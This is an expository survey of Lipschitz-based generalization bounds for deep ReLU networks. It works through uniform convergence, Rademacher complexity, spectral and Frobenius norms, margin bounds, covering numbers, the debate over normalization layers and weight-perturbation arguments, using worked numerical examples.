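# Lipschitz-based generalization bounds for deep neural networks

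## What a generalization bound is and which tools the proofs use

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on the examples it learned from. Deep neural networks often have more weights (the adjustable numbers inside them) than training examples, and classical bounds, which depend roughly on the number of weights, are then too loose to be useful. Lipschitz-based bounds instead depend on how sensitive the network's output is to changes in its input or weights. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its argument, and the smallest such multiple is its Lipschitz constant. Whether the argument is the input or the weights, the norms of the weight matrices, which measure how large the matrices are, give an upper limit on the constant. Researchers hope that a huge network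 with modest norms behaves, statistically, like a much smaller model. This hope is decades old, and *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (Telgarsky, 2021) credits a 1996 paper by Peter Bartlett with the proof that norms and generalization can vary while the architecture stays fixed.

### Training error, test error and the gap

Take a classification problem with $m$ labelled examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m)$, all independent draws from one unknown distribution. A predictor $f$ has a test error and a training error,

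$$L(f)=\Pr[f(x)\neq y],\qquad \hat L(f)=\frac{1}{m}\,\#\{i : f(x_i)\neq y_i\},$$

and the generalization gap is $L(f)-\hat L(f)$. A small gap does not make a predictor good. A predictor that gives every image the same label has a tiny gap and a terrible test error. What a small gap does is make the training error trustworthy, and Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, accordingly put this quantity at the centre of their account of classical learning theory.

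For a predictor fixed before anyone looks at the data, the gap is a matter of elementary probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, gives

$$\Pr\big[L(f)-\hat L(f)\ge t\big]\le e^{-2mt^2}.$$

With $m=50{,}000$ the gap stays below 0.7 percentage points with 99% probability. This argument doesn't apply to a trained $f$, because training picks $f$ using those same examples. In the extreme case, $f$ is a lookup table that stores the training labels and guesses on everything else, so it has zero training error but does no better than guessing on test data.

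The classical repair is to ask for more: the gap should be small for every predictor in some class $\mathcal F$ at the same time, so that it no longer matters which one the training procedure picks. The object of study becomes the worst deviation, $\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|L(f)-\hat L(f)|$, and a class for which it shrinks to zero as $m$ grows, at a rate that does not depend on the data distribution, has the uniform convergence property. For a finite class the proof takes one line. Each predictor violates the Hoeffding limit with probability at most $e^{-2mt^2}$, so the chance that any of them does is at most $|\mathcal F|e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies

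$$L(f)\le \hat L(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, 2017) points out that many later ways of controlling capacity follow a similar argument. The bound divides some measure of the richness of the class, here $\ln|\mathcal F|$, by the number of examples and takes the square root. Most of the work goes into finding a better measure.

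### Why counting weights gives nothing

Suppose a network has $P$ weights, each stored in 32 bits. The class then contains at most $2^{32P}$ functions, so $\ln|\mathcal F|$ is at most about $22P$ and the bound above is roughly $\sqrt{11P/m}$. A bound on an error rate is vacuous once it exceeds 1, which happens here when the network has more than about one weight for every eleven examples.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension makes rounding unnecessary. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning two labels to the points, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) gives the example of straight lines in the plane, which can separate three points in every possible way if the three are not on one line, but cannot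 do this for any four points. Their VC dimension is therefore 3. In terms of the VC dimension, the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{VC}\cdot\ln m/m}$.

For networks with the ReLU activation $\sigma(z)=\max\{0,z\}$, the usual choice in practice, the VC dimension is known almost exactly. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that a network with $P$ weights in $d$ layers has VC dimension at most of order $Pd\log P$, and they built networks that reach order $Pd\log(P/d)$. A fully connected network of width $h$ has about $dh^2$ weights, so its VC dimension is about $d^2h^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. The capacity in their construction comes from encoding a long string of labels in the binary digits of a single first-layer weight. Later layers read the digits out block by block, so extra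 depth allows longer strings. Nobody expects training to find such weights, but a bound for the whole class has to cover them.

Real networks trained by ordinary means can come close to this worst case. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They replaced the true labels with random ones and trained standard networks without retuning anything. An Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels and 9.8% test accuracy, which is about chance. With the true labels, the same architecture also reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy was 86% without any explicit regularization. A plain fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 units also fitted the random labels perfectly.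 They also constructed a two-layer ReLU network with $2m+n$ weights that can produce any labelling of $m$ points in $n$ dimensions.

The same architecture has a generalization gap of 14 points on the true labels and 90 points on random ones. A bound that covers every setting of the weights and every data distribution must therefore be at least about 0.9 at this sample size, and it has the same value for both labellings. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, call any analysis that only counts possible labellings "doomed" for this reason. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, make the broader point that classical theory would have held that uniform convergence can't explain such models and would have expected them to generalize badly, which they do not.

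One way to address this problem within uniform convergence is to use a smaller class. If the network trained on true labels has smaller norms than the one trained on random labels, it belongs to a smaller class, and the bound for that class can be smaller. The norms are unknown before training, so the proof establishes a bound for each of a sequence of classes with increasing norm limits and divides the failure probability $\delta$ among them. After training, one uses the bound for the smallest class that contains the trained network. This usually adds only a logarithmic term to the bound.

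### The linear case

For linear predictors $x\mapsto w^\top x$, this programme gives a bound that does not depend on the dimension of $w$. If $\|w\|\le M$ and every input satisfies $\|x\|\le B$, the gap for a Lipschitz loss is at most of order $MB/\sqrt m$. In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) take this result as their model and ask whether deep networks have a similar bound that depends on norms but not on depth or width.

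The proof goes through Rademacher complexity. Let $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_m$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. The Rademacher complexity of a class $\mathcal F$ on the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ is

$$\mathcal R(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{\xi}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \xi_i f(x_i)\right].$$

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) interprets this formula in two ways. First, it measures how well the best function in the class matches pure noise. The random-label experiment tests this directly, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the value is close to 1, the largest possible, for their unrestricted networks. Second, the signs split the sample at random into two parts, and the complexity is the worst average difference between them. This second interpretation explains the link to generalization, because if no function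 in the class can perform much better on one random part of the data than on the other, then none can perform much better on the training set than on a fresh sample of the same size.

Made precise, the argument runs as follows. Replace the test error by the average error on an imaginary second sample. Swapping the $i$-th example of one sample with the $i$-th of the other changes nothing in distribution, so one may insert a random sign in front of each difference. The supremum then splits into two Rademacher terms, one per sample, and this is where the factor 2 in the theorem comes from. For any loss $\ell$ with values between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies

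$$\mathbb E\,\ell(f(x),y)\;\le\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+2\,\mathcal R(\ell\circ\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\ell\circ\mathcal F$ is the class of losses that the functions in $\mathcal F$ incur. Risk bounds of this type go back to Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*. The last term is harmless: for $m=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$ it is about 0.02.

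It remains to compute the complexity of the linear class:

$$\mathcal R=\frac1m\,\mathbb E\sup_{\|w\|\le M} w^\top\sum_i\xi_ix_i=\frac Mm\,\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_i\xi_ix_i\Big\|\le\frac Mm\sqrt{\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_i\xi_ix_i\Big\|^2}=\frac Mm\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\le\frac{MB}{\sqrt m}.$$

The first step pulls $w$ out of the sum, and the best $w$ has length $M$ and points along the random vector $\sum_i\xi_ix_i$. The next step uses Jensen's inequality (the mean of a quantity is at most the root of its mean square). When the square is multiplied out, the cross terms $\xi_i\xi_j\,x_i^\top x_j$ average to zero because the signs are independent. The random signs make the $x_i$ cancel enough that the sum has length about $B\sqrt m$ rather than $Bm$, regardless of the dimension.

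The choice of norm matters even for linear predictors. In *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari use one argument to prove bounds for a family of norms. When the constraints are on the sum of the absolute entries of $w$ and the largest absolute entry of $x$, their bound includes a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the input dimension. The choice matters far more for deep networks because it must be made for every layer.

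### ReLU networks and the size of a matrix

A feedforward ReLU network of depth $d$ computes

$$f(x)=W_d\,\sigma(W_{d-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1x)\cdots)),$$

where $W_j$ is the weight matrix of layer $j$ and $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. The width $h$ is the largest number of rows or columns of any $W_j$. The formula leaves out constant offsets, which one can imitate by giving the input an extra coordinate that always equals 1.

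The proofs rely mostly on two properties of the ReLU. It is Lipschitz with constant 1, so applying it never moves two vectors further apart. It is also positively homogeneous, meaning $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$ for every $c\ge0$, so multiplying $W_j$ by 1,000 and dividing $W_{j+1}$ by 1,000 leaves the network's function unchanged. The norm of any single layer is therefore meaningless on its own, and so is the sum of squared weights, which this rescaling can increase without limit. The rescaling does not change the product of the layers' norms, which is one reason such products appear in nearly every bound for these networks.

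Different norms capture different things. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

- The spectral norm $\|W\|$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector, which is its largest singular value. Here the singular values are $\sqrt{45}$ and $\sqrt5$, so $\|W\|\approx6.71$. The direction $(1,1)$ attains it: $W$ sends it to $(3,9)$.
- The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the root of the sum of squared entries, $\sqrt{9+16+25}=\sqrt{50}\approx7.07$. The squared singular values give the same sum, $45+5$.
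- The (2,1) norm $\|W^\top\|_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of the rows, $3+\sqrt{41}\approx9.40$. The transpose is there because the usual definition of the norm sums over columns.

The spectral and Frobenius norms are both Schatten norms. The Schatten $p$-norm of a matrix is the $p$-norm of its singular values, so $p=2$ gives the Frobenius norm and $p=\infty$ gives the spectral norm.

These norms always satisfy $\|W\|\le\|W\|_F\le\|W^\top\|_{2,1}$, and for an $h\times h$ matrix each can exceed the one before it by a factor of up to $\sqrt h$. So a bound advertised as independent of size may have no $h$ in its formula and still grow with the width, if the norm it uses grows.

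### Margins and the ramp loss

Homogeneity causes a second difficulty. Multiply the last layer by 1,000 and every score grows a thousandfold, while the predicted classes, and with them the test error, stay as they were. A bound proportional to a product of norms would grow a thousandfold too. The cure is to divide by the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

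$$\mathrm{margin}(f,x,y)=f(x)_y-\max_{j\ne y}f(x)_j.$$

The margin is positive exactly when the correct class has a strictly higher score than every other class, and multiplying all the scores by a positive constant multiplies the margin by the same constant. For two classes with labels $\pm1$ and a single real output, $y f(x)$ serves as the margin.

The margin also deals with a technical obstacle. Classification error jumps from 0 to 1 when the margin crosses zero, so it is not a Lipschitz function of the scores, and knowing that the scores change slowly does not help directly. The ramp loss replaces the jump with a slope. For a threshold $\gamma>0$ it is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when the margin is at least $\gamma$, and $1-\mathrm{margin}/\gamma$ in between. It never falls below the classification error and never exceeds the indicator that the margin is at most $\gamma$.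 Write $\hat L_\gamma(f)$ for the fraction of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$, and $\mathcal F_\gamma$ for the class of ramp losses of functions in $\mathcal F$. The general theorem then becomes the margin bound

$$L(f)\le\hat L_\gamma(f)+2\,\mathcal R(\mathcal F_\gamma)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

A larger threshold $\gamma$ makes the ramp gentler and the complexity term smaller, but it also raises $\hat L_\gamma$ because more training examples have margins below $\gamma$. Choosing $\gamma$ after training adds only a small term to the bound. In the two-class version by Kakade and colleagues, this term grows like $\sqrt{\log\log(1/\gamma)/m}$.

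To get from $\mathcal R(\mathcal F_\gamma)$ back to the network itself one needs the contraction inequality. If $\phi$ is a function of one real variable with Lipschitz constant $\rho$, then

$$\mathcal R(\phi\circ\mathcal F)\le\rho\,\mathcal R(\mathcal F).$$

The ramp has slope $1/\gamma$, so for a single real output $\mathcal R(\mathcal F_\gamma)\le\mathcal R(\mathcal F)/\gamma$, and a linear predictor has a gap term of $2MB/(\gamma\sqrt m)$. Proofs that have an absolute value or a norm around the random sum use a second version of the inequality, with an extra factor of 2 that Golowich and colleagues describe as generally unavoidable. A single factor of 2 matters little, but a proof that strips off the ReLUs one layer at a time picks up another at every layer, and together they multiply to a factor exponential in the depth.

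### Covering numbers and Dudley's integral

In multiclass classification the network's output is a vector, so the contraction inequality for a single real variable does not apply directly. Proofs can use covering numbers instead. Evaluating a function on the $m$ training inputs gives a list of numbers, or a point in Euclidean space, so a function class gives a set of points. The covering number $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of points from this set such that every point in the set lies within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. If this number is finite, finitely many functions approximate the whole class on the training inputs to within $\varepsilon$.

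For functions with values in $[0,1]$ a single cover already gives a bound, of $\varepsilon/\sqrt m+\sqrt{2\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon)/m}$. The first term is the price of moving each function to its nearest representative and the second is the bound for a finite class. One does better by using many covers at once. Start from the zero function and approach $f$ through finer and finer covers, halving the distance each time. The late steps choose among many representatives, but they are short, so they add little. Summing over the steps gives Dudley's entropy integral, here in the form that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky use:

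$$\mathcal R(\mathcal F)\le\inf_{\alpha>0}\left(\frac{4\alpha}{\sqrt m}+\frac{12}{m}\int_\alpha^{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon\right).$$

The most important case is $\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon)\le C^2/\varepsilon^2$. The integral is then $C\ln(\sqrt m/\alpha)$, and $\alpha=1/\sqrt m$ gives a complexity of order $C\ln m/m$, so the task for deep networks is to find $C$. Linear predictors have covers of this kind with $C$ of order $MB\sqrt m$. For them, Dudley's integral gives $MB\ln m/\sqrt m$, which is the direct result with an unnecessary factor of $\ln m$.

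The four core papers on the subject use three different tools. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, and later Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, bound the Rademacher complexity directly. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky use covering numbers. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues use the PAC-Bayes method, which uses random perturbations of the weights.

### A numerical example

Formulas with different norms are hard to compare by eye, so it helps to evaluate them all on the same network. Let every weight matrix, including the first and last, be $100\times100$, with the following values.

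| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Depth $d$ | 10 |
| Width $h$ | 100 |
| Training examples $m$ | 50,000 |
| Largest input length $B$ | 1 |
| Margin $\gamma$ | 1 |
| Spectral norm of each layer | 1 |
| Frobenius norm of each layer | 2 |
| (2,1) norm of each layer | 20 |

The last entry follows from the one above it if all 100 rows of a matrix are equally long, each with length 0.2. This is the least favourable case for this norm, because it gives the largest value that a Frobenius norm of 2 permits. The other choices are favourable. The Frobenius norm is only twice the spectral norm, so the squared singular values add up to 4, whereas they could add up to 100 for a $100\times100$ matrix of spectral norm 1. The margin is as good as it can be, because neither a matrix of spectral norm 1 nor the ReLU lengthens a vector. The vector of scores therefore has length at most 1, and with 100 classes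 the margin cannot exceed 1.005.

Constants and logarithms differ from proof to proof. Dropping them leaves a rough size for each bound, which is enough to distinguish 0.1 from 1,000. The network has $P=dh^2=100{,}000$ weights, two for every example. Its VC dimension is about $d^2h^2=10^6$, so the bound from counting weights is roughly $\sqrt{10^6/50{,}000}\approx4.5$, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A linear predictor with $M=B=\gamma=1$ and the same number of examples has a bound of roughly $1/\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx0.0045$, smaller by a factor of $dh=1{,}000$.

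## Lipschitz continuity in the input, and why it is not enough alone

The norms of a network's layers limit how fast its output can change with its input. To see this, follow two inputs $x$ and $x'$ through the network. Multiplying by $W_1$ stretches the difference between them by at most $\|W_1\|$, and the ReLU does not stretch it further. The next layer stretches the remaining difference by at most $\|W_2\|$, and so on up to the output:

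$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le\|W_d\|\cdots\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\,\|x-x'\|.$$

We write $L$, without an argument, for the Lipschitz constant in the input, which satisfies $L\le\prod_j\|W_j\|$. In the numerical example, every spectral norm is 1, so $L\le1$. If every spectral norm were 2, the bound would be $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this product as arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks because it is easy to compute, but potentially far too conservative. The bound holds for any activation with Lipschitz constant 1 and does not use the fact that the slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1.

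### When the product is too large

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. On each piece every ReLU is either on or off, and the network multiplies its input by a matrix

$$W_d\,D_{d-1}\,W_{d-1}\cdots D_1\,W_1,$$

where $D_j$ is diagonal, with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The true $L$ is the largest spectral norm among these matrices, a fact that *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) uses in its proof of the product bound. For that norm to equal the product, the direction in which $W_1$ sends its most stretched vector must be the very direction that $W_2$ stretches most, the ReLUs in between must let it through, and the same must hold at every later layer.

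If both layers of a two-layer network use the earlier matrix $W$, with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$ and spectral norm $\sqrt{45}$, the product of the spectral norms is 45. The network's true Lipschitz constant is 41.2, because $W$ stretches the direction $(1,1)$ most but sends it to the direction $(1,3)$, about 27 degrees away, which the second layer stretches by less than $\sqrt{45}$.

That is a small loss, but it can be total. Let

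$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1000&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1000\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product of the spectral norms is a million, but the true Lipschitz constant is 0. The first layer feeds only the first hidden unit and the second layer uses only the second, so the output is always 0.

It is hard to determine how much the product overestimates $L$ for real networks, because computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard, as Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*. They also refined the product by including a factor for the alignment between each pair of successive layers. If the leading singular vectors of two layers are independent and random, then in high dimension their overlap is at most $1/\pi$, whatever the pattern of active ReLUs. For ten layers that each stretch a single direction, the product would then be too large by a factor of at least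 about $\pi^9\approx30{,}000$. However, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that trained layers are not independent. In Virmaux and Scaman's experiments, the refinement reduced the bound by a factor of up to 8, but the bound for AlexNet, an early image classifier, remained extremely large. They left open whether AlexNet's true constant is also that large. Gradients at data points give a lower bound on $L$, which *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) compares with the product.

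More is known about networks with random weights, before training. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) studied a standard initialization in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. Each square hidden matrix has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies the product of spectral norms by more than 11,000. They proved that for very wide networks with one output and no offsets, the true constant is of order $\sqrt{n\ln(ek)}$, where $k$ is the number of hidden layers. This expression grows by a factor of 1.8 over the same range. For smooth activations, Evangelidis and Krahmer (2026) showed in *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks* that the local constant also does not grow with width, at initialization or during "lazy" training, in which the weights stay close to their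 starting values.

Still, no bound on the Lipschitz constant that uses only the spectral norms can be tighter than their product. Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, proved that for any choice of spectral norms, some ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant exactly equal to the product. With square layers, one can take each $W_j$ to be the identity times its chosen spectral norm. The ReLUs then have no effect on inputs with non-negative coordinates, so the network multiplies these inputs by the product of the norms.

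### What a Lipschitz constant alone guarantees

Suppose we could compute the true $L$ and it was small. To see what this would imply, consider the class of all $L$-Lipschitz functions on the cube $[0,1]^n$, whether or not a network can represent them.

Cut the cube into $N=(L/\varepsilon)^n$ smaller cubes with side $\varepsilon/L$. To keep the count simple, measure the distance between inputs by their largest coordinate difference. A function in the class changes by at most $\varepsilon$ between the centres of neighbouring cubes. If one rounds its value at each centre to a multiple of $\varepsilon$, the rounded value can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same from one cube to the next. That leaves about $3^N$ possible tables of rounded values, and each table determines the function to within $\varepsilon$. In the other direction, one can place a small tent in every cube, pointing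 up or down, with slopes of at most $L$. This gives $2^N$ functions, any two of which differ by $\varepsilon$ somewhere. So the logarithm of the covering number is of order

$$\ln\mathcal N_\infty(\varepsilon)\approx\left(\frac L\varepsilon\right)^n,$$

where the subscript marks that the distance between two functions is their largest difference anywhere on the cube. Euclidean distance between inputs makes matters worse: lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give an upper limit of order $(4\sqrt n/\varepsilon)^n$ for $L=1$.

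Functions that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere are within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon\sqrt m$ on the $m$ training inputs, so Dudley's integral becomes

$$\mathcal R\le\inf_{\alpha>0}\left(4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt m}\int_\alpha^1\left(\frac L\varepsilon\right)^{n/2}d\varepsilon\right).$$

For $n>2$ the lower end dominates the integral. The two terms balance at $\alpha=Lm^{-1/n}$, and the complexity is of order $Lm^{-1/n}$.

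A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32$ pixels with three colour values each, so $n=3{,}072$. With 50,000 training images, $m^{-1/n}\approx0.996$, so the bound is less than half a percent smaller than with one image. Halving it would take $2^{3072}$ (a 925-digit number) times as many images, whereas halving the bound for a linear predictor takes four times as many. In the numerical example, where $n=100$ and $L\le1$, the rough size of the bound is 0.90, about 200 times the linear predictor's 0.0045.

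A tighter proof would not solve the problem, because a function with a small Lipschitz constant can still fit random labels. Random points in a 3,072-dimensional unit cube are about $\sqrt{3072/6}\approx22.6$ apart, and among 50,000 of them almost certainly no two are closer than 20. A function that rises from $-1$ to $+1$ over a distance of 20 has slope 0.1. So for any labelling of the 50,000 points, some function with Lipschitz constant 0.1 fits every label with full margin, just as the networks of Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels.

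Real images occupy only part of the cube, which improves the bound slightly. *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) replaces $n$ with the doubling dimension $D$ of the data, defined so that $2^D$ balls of half the radius can cover any ball. The rate becomes $m^{-1/(D+1)}$, which is still 0.6 for $D=20$ and 50,000 examples.

The largest difference anywhere may also be too strict a distance. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) uses the mean-square difference instead and approximates Lipschitz functions by low-degree polynomials, which need far fewer parameters. For standard Gaussian inputs, every 1-Lipschitz function has a degree-3 polynomial approximation with a root-mean-square error of at most 1/2. But in 3,072 dimensions such a polynomial still has almost five billion coefficients, and the approximation is crude, since the function's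 own standard deviation is at most 1.

Networks form a far smaller class than Lipschitz functions. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, proved that for networks of depth $d$ and width $h$ whose weights are at most $b\ge1$ in size, the logarithm of the covering number is at most a constant times

$$h^2d\,\ln\frac{(h+1)^d\,b^d}{\varepsilon},$$

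and, once depth and width are at least 60, at least a smaller constant times the same expression. Halving $\varepsilon$ adds a fixed amount to this expression, while it multiplies $(L/\varepsilon)^n$ by $2^n$. A useful bound for high-dimensional data therefore has to exploit the fact that the function is a network, built from a limited number of matrices. The product of spectral norms still appears in such bounds. In the spectral complexity of Bartlett and colleagues, for example, it comes with a second factor that sums over the layers.

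### Local constants and nearby training points

Another response is to keep the Lipschitz idea but apply it only near the data. Than divides the input space into $N$ cells. Let $m_i$ be the number of training examples in cell $i$, $\lambda_i$ the average distance between those examples and a new input from the same cell, and $L_i$ the Lipschitz constant of the trained network's loss within the cell. If $T$ cells contain at least one example and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average loss on new data exceeds the average training loss by at most

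$$\sum_i\frac{m_i}{m}\lambda_iL_i+(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2N/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{2T\ln(2N/\delta)}{m},$$

where the sum runs over the occupied cells.

The sum accounts for the error from replacing a new input with a training example from the same cell. The other terms account for the error in estimating each cell's probability from the number of examples in it. The network may be very steep, or even discontinuous, where data never fall, and the bound applies to one trained network rather than a whole class. Than contrasts this bound with an earlier one that contains $\sqrt{N/m}$, where $N$ can grow exponentially with the dimension, and argues that the new bound avoids this problem because $N$ appears only inside a logarithm.

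The bound still depends on the dimension through $T$ and $\lambda_i$. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the last two terms stay below 0.1 only if at most ten cells are occupied. In 3,072 dimensions, so few cells are still wide. For example, cutting the unit cube in half along three axes gives eight cells but reduces the typical distance between two random points in the same cell only from 22.63 to 22.62. With many small cells, nearly every example has its own cell, so $T$ approaches $m$ and the bound is vacuous. The bound can be useful only if the data form a few tight clusters or the loss is extremely flat around them.

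Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks*, do without cells and without probability. They match each test point $(\tilde x,\tilde y)$ to a training point. If the network fits the training data perfectly, the triangle inequality gives

$$\text{test error}\le C^2\cdot\operatorname*{average}_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)}\;\min_{(x,y)}\big(\|W_1(\tilde x-x)\|+\|\tilde y-y\|\big)^2.$$

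Here the test error is the mean squared error, the minimum runs over the training points, and $C$ is the larger of 1 and the Lipschitz constant of the layers after the first. The training and test data need not come from the same distribution. But the formula requires the test points and their labels, and anyone who has those can measure the test error directly. The formula is therefore useful for explaining the test error, but it can't predict that error from the training set.

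To make $C$ independent of the architecture, Bapu and colleagues assume that there are no more training examples than input dimensions, that the training inputs are linearly independent, and that no layer is wider than the one before it. They then construct a network that fits the data exactly. Its first layer is essentially a linear regression and the later layers pass the result on unchanged, so $C=1$ at any depth. CIFAR-10 is far from satisfying the first assumption, since it has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions.

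In January 2026 Bapu and colleagues added experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 20 test images and mostly 20 to 200 training images. For the constructed networks, which nobody would train in practice, the bound was on average 1.22 times the test error. For networks trained from random weights it was 34.5 times the test error, and they attribute this larger ratio to the crude estimate of $C$ by spectral norms. The distance from a test point to its nearest training point also shrinks only like $m^{-1/n}$ when the data fill all $n$ dimensions.

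### The disagreement over normalization layers

Most modern networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals between the weight matrices. Batch normalization subtracts the mean of each unit's signal over many examples and divides by its standard deviation. Layer normalization does the same across the units of one layer, for each example separately. Both add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.

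Than argues that batch normalization layers can reduce the Lipschitz constant exponentially. If the means and standard deviations are fixed numbers, batch normalization divides each coordinate by a constant. Its Lipschitz constant is then about one over the smallest standard deviation, and the product bound is multiplied by that factor. When the standard deviations are well above 1, twenty such layers shrink the bound greatly. Than measured a combined factor of about $10^{-25}$ in a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10.

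The same paper gives $10^{50}$ as an example of the product of weight norms for a ResNet18, so a factor of about $10^{25}$ remains. Some of the reduction also only cancels growth in the weight norms, because doubling a weight matrix doubles the standard deviations after it. Than leaves out the adjustable scale that normally follows each normalization and can undo its effect. For layer normalization, the worst case is large because an input whose coordinates are all equal has zero variance, and with a typical $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-5}$ the bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant is 316.

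Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*. They proved that the worst-case input constant of a batch-normalized network can grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix is orthogonal and so has spectral norm 1. Their input is a whole batch of examples, and the normalization uses that batch's statistics, which change with the input.

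The proof follows two batches that are exponentially close together. The feature columns are linearly dependent in one batch and only nearly dependent in the other. At every layer, suitable orthogonal matrices followed by rescaling spread the nearly dependent columns further apart, until they point in clearly different directions. The dependent columns stay dependent because no layer can increase the rank of the batch. The two outputs therefore end up a fixed distance apart.

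The growth comes from dividing by very small numbers. Without $\varepsilon$, even a single normalization layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it maps two tiny columns with opposite signs to two opposite columns of length 1. The exponential rate is therefore mainly informative for the version with $\varepsilon$, and Soleymani and colleagues say the same qualitative conclusion applies to that version.

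The two results are compatible. Than gives an upper bound for a network with fixed statistics and large variances, which is how batch-normalized networks normally run after training. Soleymani and colleagues give a lower bound for the worst pair of batches when the statistics change with the batch, as they do during training. Such pairs are rare. In their experiments, the constructed pairs separated exponentially with depth, but for small random perturbations even the 95th percentile of the growth stayed nearly flat.

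## Lipschitz continuity in the weights, and bounds that count parameters

The values of its $P$ weights determine a network, whereas no finite list of numbers determines an arbitrary Lipschitz function. A generalization bound can use this fact by treating the network's output as a function of its weights rather than its input. If a small change in the weights always produces a small change in the function the network computes, then finitely many settings of the weights approximate all the others, and the number of settings needed limits the capacity of the class.

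### Changing one layer at a time

Let $f$ have weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_d$ and let $g$ have $V_1,\dots,V_d$, all with spectral norm at most $s$, and let the input $x$ have length at most $B$. Turn $f$ into $g$ in $d$ steps, replacing $W_1$ with $V_1$, then $W_2$ with $V_2$, and so on. The networks before and after step $j$ differ only in layer $j$, so both feed the same vector into that layer. The vector has length at most $Bs^{j-1}$, because each earlier layer stretches it by at most $s$. The outputs of layer $j$ therefore differ by at most $Bs^{j-1}\|W_j-V_j\|$, and the remaining $d-j$ layers stretch this difference by at most $s^{d-j}$. The exponents add up to $d-1$ for every $j$, and the triangle inequality gives

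$$\|f(x)-g(x)\|\le B\,s^{d-1}\sum_{j=1}^d\|W_j-V_j\|.$$

*Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Long and Sedghi, 2019) uses this argument. The factor $s^{d-1}$ is necessary. If every $W_j$ is $s$ times the identity and every $V_j$ is $s-\delta$ times the identity, the outputs on a non-negative input of length $B$ differ by $B(s^d-(s-\delta)^d)$, which for small $\delta$ is almost exactly the bound. When the layers have different norms, the change in layer $j$ is multiplied by the length of the signal entering that layer and by the Lipschitz constants of the later layers. In *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift* (2026), the hidden signals have a fixed maximum length, so the norms of the earlier layers do not appear in the bound.

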